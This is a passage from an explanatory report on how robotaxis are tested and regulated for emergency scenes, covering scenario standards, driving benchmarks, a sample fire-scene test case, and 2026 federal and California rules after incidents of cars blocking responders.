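The highway experiment reached 100 percent coverage under certain conditions, meaning that the scenarios captured what was in the recordings. The paper left the completeness of the recordings to future work. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies a newer method to traffic in six simulated towns, with 20 to 60 vehicles in each run. If neither the recordings nor the simulated towns include a fire hose, a library can score 100 percent without one.

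A second standard, ISO 21448, deals with situations that nobody thought to list. It covers hazards caused by "functional insufficiencies" (ISO, 2022), where nothing in the system broke but it was not capable enough. According to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report from the automotive testing standards group ASAM, a developer must show that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and that the chance of meeting an unknown, unsafe one is low enough. In a draft of the standard, ISO (2021) labeled the unknown hazardous scenarios "Area 3".

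Emergency scenes no longer belong in Area 3, because companies have known about the hoses, tape and ignored hand signals for years. In its July 2026 letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) called the inability to detect such situations and respond appropriately a "functional insufficiency", a term from ISO 21448. Under that standard, a developer should therefore be able to show that its cars handle emergency scenes.

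### What recent public benchmarks contain

A benchmark is a shared set of tests that lets researchers compare systems. Many driving benchmarks run in CARLA, a free simulator.

*SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built entirely around emergency vehicles. It links the CARLA simulator to a second one that coordinates traffic across a road network. Cars follow rules for making way rather than scripted paths, so a boxed-in car may react late or clear the lane only partly. In two of the benchmark's seven types of interaction, other vehicles make room for the emergency vehicle. In four, the emergency vehicle crosses a red light or a stop sign, and in the last it uses the shoulder to turn right.

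In one test, seven trained prediction programs and two simple formulas predicted where each vehicle would go over the next five seconds. The formula that assumed every vehicle would keep its current speed and direction had an average error of 1.44 meters, compared with 1.88 meters for the best trained program. The trained programs did worst when the emergency vehicle ran a stop sign through crossing traffic, with an average error of 4.82 meters, about the length of a car.

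Five vision-language models then sorted 105 videos into normal driving, near misses and collisions. The most accurate model got 70 percent right, but 74 of the videos showed normal driving, so labeling every video normal would have produced exactly the same scores.

These results raise concern about software trained only on ordinary traffic, but they are weak evidence about robotaxis. The researchers did not retrain any of the programs, and the prediction tests used one recorded episode of each type. The cameras and lidar were mounted on the emergency vehicle, so the videos show the view from that vehicle rather than from a robotaxi in its way. None of the seven types includes a hose, tape or an officer.

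*HiDrive* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of situations, with 330 short routes and 94 scenarios grouped into 30 abilities. These include pulling over for police, getting past a crash, crossing an intersection with dead traffic lights and moving through a red light to let an emergency vehicle pass. The best of ten research systems scored 46.6 out of 100, whereas the best systems score about 89 on Bench2Drive, an older benchmark. All ten had trained on Bench2Drive's data, so part of the drop probably comes from unfamiliar scenery and objects. The descriptions of the 30 abilities mention cones and broken-down vehicles, but no hoses, tape or people directing traffic.

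Two tests in *OVPD* (2026), a dataset from a driving competition, closely resemble real crashes. In one, a hidden ambulance runs a red light, as the fire truck did at Turk and Polk. In the other, the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped vehicle, as at Culver City. Researchers evidently do include emergencies that they can describe with a few positions and speeds.

### Too many layouts

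Scenario libraries may lack improvised layouts partly because responders can arrange a street in too many ways. Suppose a scene can contain six kinds of object: a fire engine, a hose, tape, cones, flares and a person directing traffic. Each is either absent or in one of five places, which gives six possibilities per object and 6⁶ = 46,656 static arrangements. If the crew changes the layout twice while the car is there, the car encounters three arrangements in a row, and there are about 100 trillion possible sequences.

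A computer can generate all of those, though nobody could write them by hand. At 30 seconds per run, a thousand machines could run the 46,656 still layouts in 23 minutes. Engineers could also choose about 50 layouts that together include every pair of objects in every combination of places. Testing these would catch most failures caused by one or two objects, but not those that depend on a particular arrangement of four.

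Engineers can't run all 100 trillion sequences, so they would have to test a random sample. The sample size depends on the failure rate they want to rule out and hardly at all on the number of sequences. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 runs without a failure, whether there are 46,656 possibilities or 100 trillion. The sample also has to resemble what happens on real streets, which is harder to achieve.

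The number of possible layouts is therefore a weak explanation for their absence. It could explain why a library includes only a few hundred of the many thousands of hose scenes, but not why it includes none.

### Too few recordings

A single car rarely drives past a fire. *WOD-E2E*, a dataset that Waymo released in 2025, contains about 12 hours of driving in situations that occur less than 0.03 percent of the time. If that is a share of driving time, collecting them took at least 40,000 hours of driving. That would take one car 11 years at ten hours a day, but a fleet of 3,000 cars less than a day and a half.

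NHTSA told developers that emergency scenes are "not rare or extreme 'edge cases'", which is clearly true for a city. San Francisco's Engine 3, the busiest engine in the country, answers about 9,100 calls a year, according to Nicholson and colleagues. Many are presumably medical calls that leave no hose on the road. But even if only one call in 50 led to a hose or a taped-off street, that engine alone would account for about 180 such scenes a year.

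More data helps if the situation appears in it at all. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) describes a driving model that learned to move over for an emergency vehicle on a simulated highway only after researchers enlarged its training set. The paper shows this in an example but gives no success rate.

Large fleets have a different problem. When a company quickly draws exclusion zones around emergency scenes, its cars stay away and record fewer of the scenes it needs. It could record fire department drills instead.

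Scarce recordings were probably a real obstacle in 2018, when fleets were small, but they are a poor excuse for a company whose cars now meet emergency vehicles every day.

### Objects with a meaning

Many tests mainly score collisions. *Gen-NCAP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, offers 300 scenarios of eight unusual kinds, scored with a detailed collision measure. A car that drove over a fire hose or through a line of tape could get full marks on such a measure, because neither would count as a collision.

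A test can even reward the wrong behavior. In *TaCarla* (2026), a dataset recorded in CARLA, the "Accident" scenario consists of overtaking several parked vehicles. Overtaking is often the correct response to a minor crash, but if the parked vehicles are fire engines at work, California law may bar the driver from the whole block.

Scoring cars on route completion can make this worse. Xia and colleagues multiply the share of the route completed by a legal score and an ethics score, each of which starts at 1 and falls with every violation. Suppose a hose lies across the road 40 percent of the way along. A car that drives over it and finishes the route scores 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, unless the benchmark has a specific penalty for hoses, while a car that correctly turns around scores 0.4 × 1 × 1 = 0.4. Xia and colleagues published only a selection of their penalties, which doesn't include one for hoses.

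*WOD-E2E* raises a similar objection to a widely used score that heavily penalizes leaving the road, even when a driver does so to avoid an emergency. It instead has experts rate several possible paths and scores the car by how closely it follows the ones they prefer. This could work for hoses too, if the raters know the rules of a fire scene.

This is one of the best-supported explanations, and the fix would take fairly little work. *HiDrive* already has rules that depend on the situation. Running a red light normally reduces the legal score by 30 percent, but there is no penalty when the car does so to let an emergency vehicle through. Ignoring a police order to pull over reduces the score to zero. Someone could add a hose to the simulator and write a similar rule for it.

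### Stopping as a safe result

Most tests treat a stopped car as safe. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) trace this to the minimal risk condition, which is meant to prevent crashes, not obstruction. They reviewed 11 incidents, mostly involving robotaxis, and judged that planning was at least partly at fault in six. They worked from news reports and public records without access to the cars' logs, so these judgments are informed guesses, but they fit the many San Francisco reports of cars that stopped for an emergency vehicle and then blocked it.

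ISO 34502 excludes traffic flow, which it classes with comfort and energy use as unrelated to safety. That classification suits a robotaxi that blocks a lane of commuters, but not one that blocks an ambulance. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists interference with responders alongside crashes as a safety problem, which seems the better approach.

Tests are also too short to show how long a car would block responders. The main *SIREN-Bench* episodes last 25 to 45 seconds. If a car stopped in front of a fire engine after 20 seconds, the recording would end 5 to 25 seconds later, and the stop would look cautious even if the car would have blocked the engine for much longer.

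Penalizing every stop would be dangerous, because a car could improve its score by pushing through a crowd. A useful test has to measure both unnecessary stops and failures to stop when needed. *HiDrive* partly does this by halving the ethics score of a car that fails to yield to an emergency vehicle and penalizing one that runs out of time.

### Simulated people who don't give orders

A firefighter who gets no response from a robotaxi will try something else, but simulated people rarely do. According to *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), developers mostly test against preprogrammed road users with simple, inflexible logic.

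*HABIT* (Ramesh, Azer and Flohr, 2025) selected 4,730 movements suited to traffic from about 30,000 recorded human movements and used them for pedestrians in the CARLA simulator. Three driving systems that had almost no collisions on the standard CARLA test had up to 7.43 collisions per kilometer on the HABIT test. They also braked unnecessarily in up to 33 percent of cases. But the pedestrians in HABIT only cross the road, try to cross it or stay where they are, and none of them gives the car instructions.

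Little public data exists for teaching a car to follow hand signals. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, found only one public set of traffic police gestures, with 21 videos of people imitating eight Chinese signals, some filmed indoors. Other researchers know of a second set, which has 250 recordings of body movements but no images.

*Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025) reports a test in which three models classified eight gestures, filmed with one actor in front of a white wall. The models' F1 scores, which reach 1 when a model finds every gesture and makes no false identifications, ranged from 0.14 to 0.39. The human baseline was 0.70, so some of the gestures were hard for people too. The models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and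 current models would probably do much better. But the test was far easier than interpreting gestures at a dark intersection where several people are waving at different cars.

The hardest gap to close is the behavior of the emergency crew. Engineers can add a hose to a simulator in an afternoon, but a believable simulated fire crew has to notice what the car is doing and change its plan in response.

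### Testing behaviors instead of layouts

A driver's five duties at an emergency scene, from yielding to leaving when told, are the same in every layout. Instead of trying to collect layouts, a developer could therefore generate them by computer and test whether the car performs these duties in each one. A program can check whether a tire touched a hose without knowing in advance where the hose would be or which path the car should take.

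This convincingly answers the objection that emergency scenes are too varied to test. It also fits existing standards, since ISO 34502 has an annex on constrained random testing, in which a computer generates scenarios within set limits to find hazards nobody has listed.

Even with a short list of duties, engineers need examples of each duty in many different layouts. A car may avoid driving over a hose in daylight but fail to detect the same hose in a puddle at night.

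The duties can also conflict, as they did for the Waymo that yielded halfway through a U-turn on Nueces Street. That car might have passed separate tests of yielding and leaving. Test cases therefore have to combine duties, and someone has to decide which duty takes priority.

### One fire as a test case

Under the newer standard ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025), a test case needs an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a platform and expected results. The example here follows that form, and its distances and times are assumptions.

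The objective of the test, "Fire-01", is to find out whether a robotaxi can leave a scene that forms around it. The car has just dropped off a passenger at the right-hand curb, halfway along a 400-foot block with one lane in each direction. It is facing east, and no one is inside. The steps are:

- At 0 seconds, a fire engine stops across both lanes, 80 feet ahead of the car.
- By 20 seconds, firefighters have laid a hose across the street, 40 feet ahead of the car. It fills with water at 40 seconds.
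- At 25 seconds, a police officer stretches tape across the west end of the block, 200 feet behind the car.
- At 30 seconds, a firefighter faces the car, points west and waves it away. A bystander on the sidewalk beckons it east.
- When the car reaches the tape, the officer unties one end and waves it through.
- At 95 seconds, a ladder truck arrives at the west end and needs the space where the car was parked.

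The car has to turn around, which on a narrow street means a three-point turn. It needs an estimated 54 seconds to leave: 5 to respond, 25 to turn, 14 to drive 200 feet at 10 mph, and 10 for the officer to open the tape. A limit of 60 seconds after the firefighter's signal would get it out just before the ladder truck arrives.

| What the test checks | The car passes if | What a collision score would allow |
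|---|---|---|
| Hose | No tire touches it, dry or charged | Driving over it |
| Tape | It waits until the officer opens the tape | Driving through it |
| Human direction | It starts to leave within 5 seconds of the firefighter's signal and ignores the bystander | Ignoring the firefighter |
| Time to clear | It is out of the block within 60 seconds of the signal | Staying all night |

The car should also fail the test if a firefighter has to jump out of its way, because ISO 34502 defines a hazardous scenario as one where harm occurs unless someone or something other than the driving system prevents it.

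If the car would normally ask remote staff for help, the test should include them. An answer within a few seconds would meet the time limit, but a seven-minute wait, like the one in the power cut calculation, would not. Running the test with both delays would show how much the result depends on staffing.

The 60-second limit is the most debatable part. San Francisco's demand that cars respond immediately is reasonable but too vague to score. A fairer way to set the limit would be to time licensed drivers on the same case in a driving simulator. ISO 34502 allows a competent and careful human driver as a reference, and the simulator results would also provide some of the human comparison that the incident reports lack.

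Engineers could then vary the case. Five hose positions, four tape positions, three kinds of uniform, two light levels and four arrival times for the ladder truck make 480 concrete scenarios. The table would work unchanged for most of them. Scenarios in which a second hose behind the car leaves it no way out would need different criteria, because the right response would be to stay against the curb and leave room for the truck.

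Simulation is the obvious way to test all 480. A handful should also run on a closed course with real firefighters, who will do things that engineers didn't think to program. Fire departments already hold hose drills, so a company could ask to bring a car to one.

Whether developers build a test scenario for an improvised scene layout depends partly on their priorities. One typical use of ISO 34505 is to focus tests on high-risk or high-frequency scenarios. Fire scenes are rare per mile driven, and they also look low-risk if developers count only collisions as harm. They would rank much higher if developers also counted blocking an ambulance.

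## Government responses in 2026

In a 2026 letter, the federal government treated a blocked ambulance as a harm in itself, and California did the same in binding rules that year. Regulators can use this approach to push developers to test for emergency scenes.

### The federal letter of July 8

On July 8, 2026, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison wrote to the companies developing driverless cars that his agency had identified "a clear pattern" of their vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. He said the companies should immediately focus their resources on fixing the problem. In the letter, which NHTSA published, he called a driverless car that can't interact safely with responders "a danger to the general public". He named no company, but Axios thought Waymo was unmistakably the target.

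Morrison called the problem a "functional insufficiency", the ISO 21448 term for a system that isn't capable enough. The word "defect" does not appear in the letter, though NHTSA's main power over carmakers is to make them recall vehicles with a safety defect, as it pressed Tesla to do over Autopilot.

Morrison told developers that NHTSA would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. He noted that human drivers who impede responders face fines and even jail, but he listed no penalty for a company and set no standard for its cars. He wrote only that NHTSA would keep using its enforcement authority against developers that didn't address significant safety concerns. A week later, Axios reported that NHTSA often opens investigations into similar concerns but had not opened one in this case.

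NHTSA had already made emergency responders one of nine topics at a workshop in November 2025, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). On March 10, 2026, nine days after the Austin shooting, the agency's administrator held a public discussion with the chief executives of Waymo, Zoox and the truck developer Aurora.

On July 30, three weeks after the letter, NHTSA announced five measures, most of which make it easier to put automated vehicles on the road. Zoox, for example, received permission to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years, according to *Green Lights and Red Flags*, a law firm's summary (Fischer, 2026). The measure most relevant to responders is a public docket for new federal guidance, which will cover emergency scenes and remote assistance. NHTSA had already begun drafting that guidance by the time of the letter,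 according to the accompanying press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*.

NHTSA's notice on the package reviews more than a year of the agency's work on automated vehicles but mentions neither the letter nor the July meetings, so the public can't learn from it what the companies promised.

A binding federal standard is probably years away. NHTSA announced in March that it had begun writing performance requirements for automated driving. It is paying $5 million for a three-year partnership with an SAE affiliate to support the work. By law, a federal safety standard and its test procedures must be practicable and stated in objective terms. The standard could therefore cover emergency scenes if NHTSA chose pass criteria that a tester can measure, such as no tire touching a hose, but a requirement to "respond appropriately" to a firefighter would be too vague.

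Congress could act sooner by passing the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced in July with the support of San Francisco's mayor, fire chief and police chief. The bill would require a 24-hour hotline with calls answered within 30 seconds, and would let officials keep automated vehicles out of an area for up to 72 hours. NHTSA would have two years to set minimum standards for how the vehicles must support responders. Fischer notes that the bill has the deadlines and civil penalties that Morrison's letter lacked. When she wrote at the end of July, the bill had not moved past introduction.

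### California's 30-second and two-minute limits

California already has similar rules. *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), most of which took effect on July 1, 2026, requires a company running driverless cars to keep a dedicated phone line for emergency officials whenever its cars are on the road. A person who knows what the cars are doing must answer within 30 seconds. Each car also needs a voice link so that a firefighter standing next to it can reach a remote operator within 30 seconds without a phone. That addresses one of the San Francisco Fire Department's main complaints from 2023.

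The limit is much shorter than the hold times during the December 2025 power cut, but it applies only to answering the call. There is no deadline for moving the car.

The law is also loosely worded. It requires the operator to be able to immobilize the car, let an official move it, "or" make it move as the official directs. Read literally, this lets a company comply with an operator who can only immobilize the car, which wouldn't help an ambulance stuck behind it. Legislators surely didn't intend that reading, and a court might not accept it, but replacing "or" with "and" would have ruled it out.

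If a car has a manual override, police and firefighters must also get access to it and training in how to use it. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so an officer couldn't drive it away, as an officer did with another car on Nueces Street in Austin. If such vehicles become common, the remote operator's powers will matter much more.

The California DMV adopted detailed rules to carry out the law on April 28, 2026. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers commercial service, and the time limits in it and the law have some gaps:

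| What the company must do | Time limit | What has no time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Answer an official's call, by phone or through the car | 30 seconds | Moving the car |
| Direct its fleet to leave or avoid an exclusion zone | 2 minutes | The last car leaving |
| Send the DMV a police notice of a traffic violation | 72 hours, or 24 if the officer asks for priority review | Any penalty |

A company must certify that it meets the phone, voice link and override requirements before the DMV will renew its permit or let it expand. Deployment permits don't expire, so the rule matters mostly when a company wants to add a city or a type of road. That still gives a company growing as fast as Waymo a strong incentive to comply.

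### One exclusion zone from start to finish

An exclusion zone order, which the law calls an "emergency geofencing message", requires a company to have its cars leave or avoid an area because of an emergency. Before a city can send these messages, it has to notify the company that it wants to start, and the company then has 30 business days to explain how to send them. A city therefore needs to give notice well before an emergency.

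Suppose a battalion chief reaches an apartment fire at 9:00 p.m. and radios a dispatcher to request a zone of 1,000 feet for one hour. The times below are assumptions, except for the legal limits:

- **9:01.** The dispatcher sends the order to each robotaxi company. It has to identify the place, for example by address or intersection, and state how long the zone should last.
- **9:03.** This is the latest that a company may direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.
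- **9:03:30.** A robotaxi 600 feet from the edge of the zone drives out at 15 mph, which takes 27 seconds if the road is clear.
- **9:04.** A second robotaxi is boxed in behind a fire engine. A firefighter uses its voice link, and a remote operator answers by 9:04:30.
- **9:06.** The firefighter gets in and drives the car away. This step takes a minute and a half, about as long as it took the officer in Austin.

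The last car leaves six minutes after the chief's request, and the legal time limit covers only two and a half of those minutes. If the fire is still burning at 10:00, the chief can extend the zone.

Six minutes is fast compared with many 2023 incidents, but it would have been too slow for Truck 5 on Post Street, whose crew gave up on its ladder position after 30 seconds. An order sent when a crew arrives mainly keeps away cars that would have come later.

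Cities could do better by having dispatchers, who are among the officials allowed to issue the order, send it when the first call comes in, while fire engines are still on their way. That might have been enough in Austin. For a zone to be in force by 2:03 a.m. under California's two-minute limit, a dispatcher would have had to send the order by 2:01, three minutes after the first call. But many alarms turn out to be false, and each false alarm would close streets to robotaxis unnecessarily.

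The consequences for a company whose car doesn't leave are less clear. The California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that any car inside a zone must exit, that no others may enter, and that violations could lead to permit restrictions or suspension. But the rule only requires the company to issue the direction within two minutes. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the agency changed its definition of the zone after commenters objected that the draft went further than AB 1777. A company could therefore argue that it complied by sending the instruction, even if a car then sat in the zone for an hour.

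Article 3.8 also does not require companies to report how they carried out zone orders, so the public has little basis for judging how well the system has worked since July 1. The DMV can ask for records of a company's "emergency response interactions", but it has to know which ones to ask about. A short report on each order, including when the last car left the zone, would provide the missing information.

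### Traffic notices without fines

Since July, a California police officer who sees an automated vehicle break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". In a traffic stop, the officer leaves it with the car's registration papers. The company must forward the notice to the DMV, which can demand the car's video and sensor data.

A notice under AB 1777 carries no fine and creates no presumption that the car is unsafe. Critics have pointed out that the law doesn't specify what happens to a company that receives a notice or fails to pass one on, according to the trucking magazine Land Line. Phil Ting, who wrote the bill, said that with enough data the DMV could track safety better and adjust permits.

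Philip Koopman sees some merit in that argument. He said in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* that a fine of several hundred dollars "doesn't mean much to a big company", and that keeping a tally of notices might be enough to motivate one. In his view, the important part is what happens after the notice.

Notices will give an incomplete record of violations at emergency scenes, because only a peace officer who observes a violation can issue one, and ordinary firefighters are generally not peace officers. If a robotaxi drives over a hose and no police officer sees it, no notice will be issued. Most of San Francisco's evidence in 2023 came from firefighters, so letting them file notices would clearly improve the record.

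### The freeway order of November 2026

The new DMV rules also let the agency restrict part of a company's service, for example by limiting its fleet size, roads or hours. The agency can do this immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". The company may ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

The DMV used that standard on November 11, 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. The week before the order became public, three Waymos had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break, in which officers use their cars to slow or hold back traffic, often to protect people working ahead. The order covers both commercial service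 and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

Waymo cars had been involved in similar incidents before. They drove into freeway construction zones on May 18, after which the DMV said there had been "prior restrictions and corrective actions". In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to prevent a recurrence, according to a TechCrunch story cited by KQED. Five months later, its cars drove into freeway construction zones again. Violations also continued after the fix in Waymo's school bus recall.

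The agency issued the order mainly because of the danger to construction workers, not because of interference with police. But the same weakness could cause both kinds of incident, because in each case the software has to recognize that people have temporarily closed a road its map shows as open. The traffic break is especially similar to the Austin cases, since the car had to recognize that a patrol car was controlling traffic.

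Fortune reported in November 2026 that, according to Waymo, the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The company also stopped driverless freeway rides elsewhere in the country, although the order applied only in California. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the company's second freeway halt in California that year.

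The order has no end date. The DMV said it would lift the order once Waymo showed that it had taken effective corrective action. As of November 18, Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

The order was quicker and more precise than the state's response in 2023, when the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet and later suspended its driverless permits. It also affected Waymo's service in other states within days, which Morrison's letter doesn't appear to have done. But most of the known cases of robotaxis blocking fire engines and ambulances happened on city streets, where the order has no effect.

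### Texas, San Francisco and federal preemption

Texas has been less demanding than California. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires companies to get state authorization before running driverless cars commercially. They have to state that the cars can follow traffic laws and reach a minimal risk condition, and give the state a plan for how responders should deal with them. The Texas DMV can suspend or restrict an authorization if the cars endanger the public, but this doesn't help an incident commander during a serious failure. Austin still has to ask companies to honor its 1,000-foot zones, whereas a California city can order them to.

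San Francisco has proposed fining robotaxi companies, which would add a penalty that California's notices lack. Assuming Waymo earns $20 a ride, its half a million weekly rides bring in $10 million. A hundred fines a week at the human driver's rate of $490 would total $49,000, or about half a percent of that revenue. Fines would have to be much larger, or rise with each repeat violation, to influence the company as much as losing freeway service did.

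California may not be able to keep all of its rules. Vehicle design is mostly a federal matter, and the legal blog Inside Global Tech argues that federal law might override the requirement for a voice link in each car. The zone orders seem less vulnerable because they govern where cars may drive, which states have traditionally controlled. However, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress in July for a voluntary federal program that could override state laws on automated vehicles. Depending on how Congress wrote it, companies in the program might be exempt from the two-minute limit.

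### Fewer crashes and uncounted delays

Waymo's strongest defense is its crash record. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to a Waymo analysis that Fortune reported in November.

That would be a large benefit. Assuming comparable drivers have about four injury crashes per million miles, they would have had 1,080 over that distance. Waymo's cars would have had about 194, or nearly 900 fewer. Even if the analysis were too favorable and the true reduction were only 50 percent, Waymo's cars would have had 540 fewer injury crashes.

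No comparable estimate exists for the harm caused when the cars block responders. The well-documented incidents include serious delays, such as the 40-minute ambulance delay during the power cut, but investigators have not confirmed that any of these delays caused a death. On that evidence, Waymo's cars have probably prevented much more harm than they have caused. Taking them all off the road because of these incidents would probably make streets more dangerous.

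Waymo's crash record is a poor argument for tolerating interference with first responders, because a car can both avoid pedestrians and get out of an ambulance's way. A car that stops whenever a situation is unclear will probably hit fewer things and block more fire engines, so some of the caution that improves Waymo's crash figures may also be causing the delays. And if a patient dies because a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, the crash figures don't include the death, because the robotaxi didn't hit anyone.

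Federal reporting has the same gap, because NHTSA's reporting order covers only crashes. From mid-June to the end of 2025, the agency received 517 reports for automated driving and 787 for driver assistance. Follow-up on such crashes had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls by July 2026. But the order did not require a report on the Waymo that blocked an ambulance on Nueces Street, because it hit nothing. The order also did not require reports on the cars that held up ambulances at Guadalupe Street.

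California's new rules require companies to report "vehicle immobilizations" every quarter, including the date, time, location and vehicle identification number for robotaxis. Companies must also report how many miles each car drove, which should make it possible to calculate a rate of immobilizations per mile. San Francisco's reports in 2023 did not allow this. The California DMV now also requires crash reports for cars in commercial service, closing the gap Koopman found after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck.

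The immobilization reports will be much more useful if they include cars that eventually drove off by themselves, as most did during the power cut. They will miss cars that never stop, such as one that drives through tape or toward a firefighter.

Measuring a delay requires records from both the ambulance and the robotaxi, because an ambulance's location data can show how long it stood still but not why. If the ambulance sat for four minutes and the robotaxi was logged 50 feet ahead of it for the same four minutes, the combined records are strong evidence of an obstruction. Someone still has to check whether something else, such as a double-parked truck, was the real cause.

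Useful reporting would cover every case in which a responder had to stop, change route, move equipment or deal with an automated vehicle. It would record when the vehicle arrived, when the responder first tried to move it and when the way was clear. Companies don't always know that they have delayed a responder, so responders need a quick way to flag incidents, perhaps a single button on the dispatch system. The details could be added later from the logs. NHTSA is drafting a rule to make its crash reporting order permanent, and it could require companies to report obstruction of responders as well.

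UC Berkeley's survey of responders, which was under way in November, may turn up unrecorded incidents. It can't provide a failure rate, because people with a bad experience are more likely to answer and responders won't remember every robotaxi that moved over properly. It could show which failures crews consider most dangerous, and therefore what the reports should cover first.
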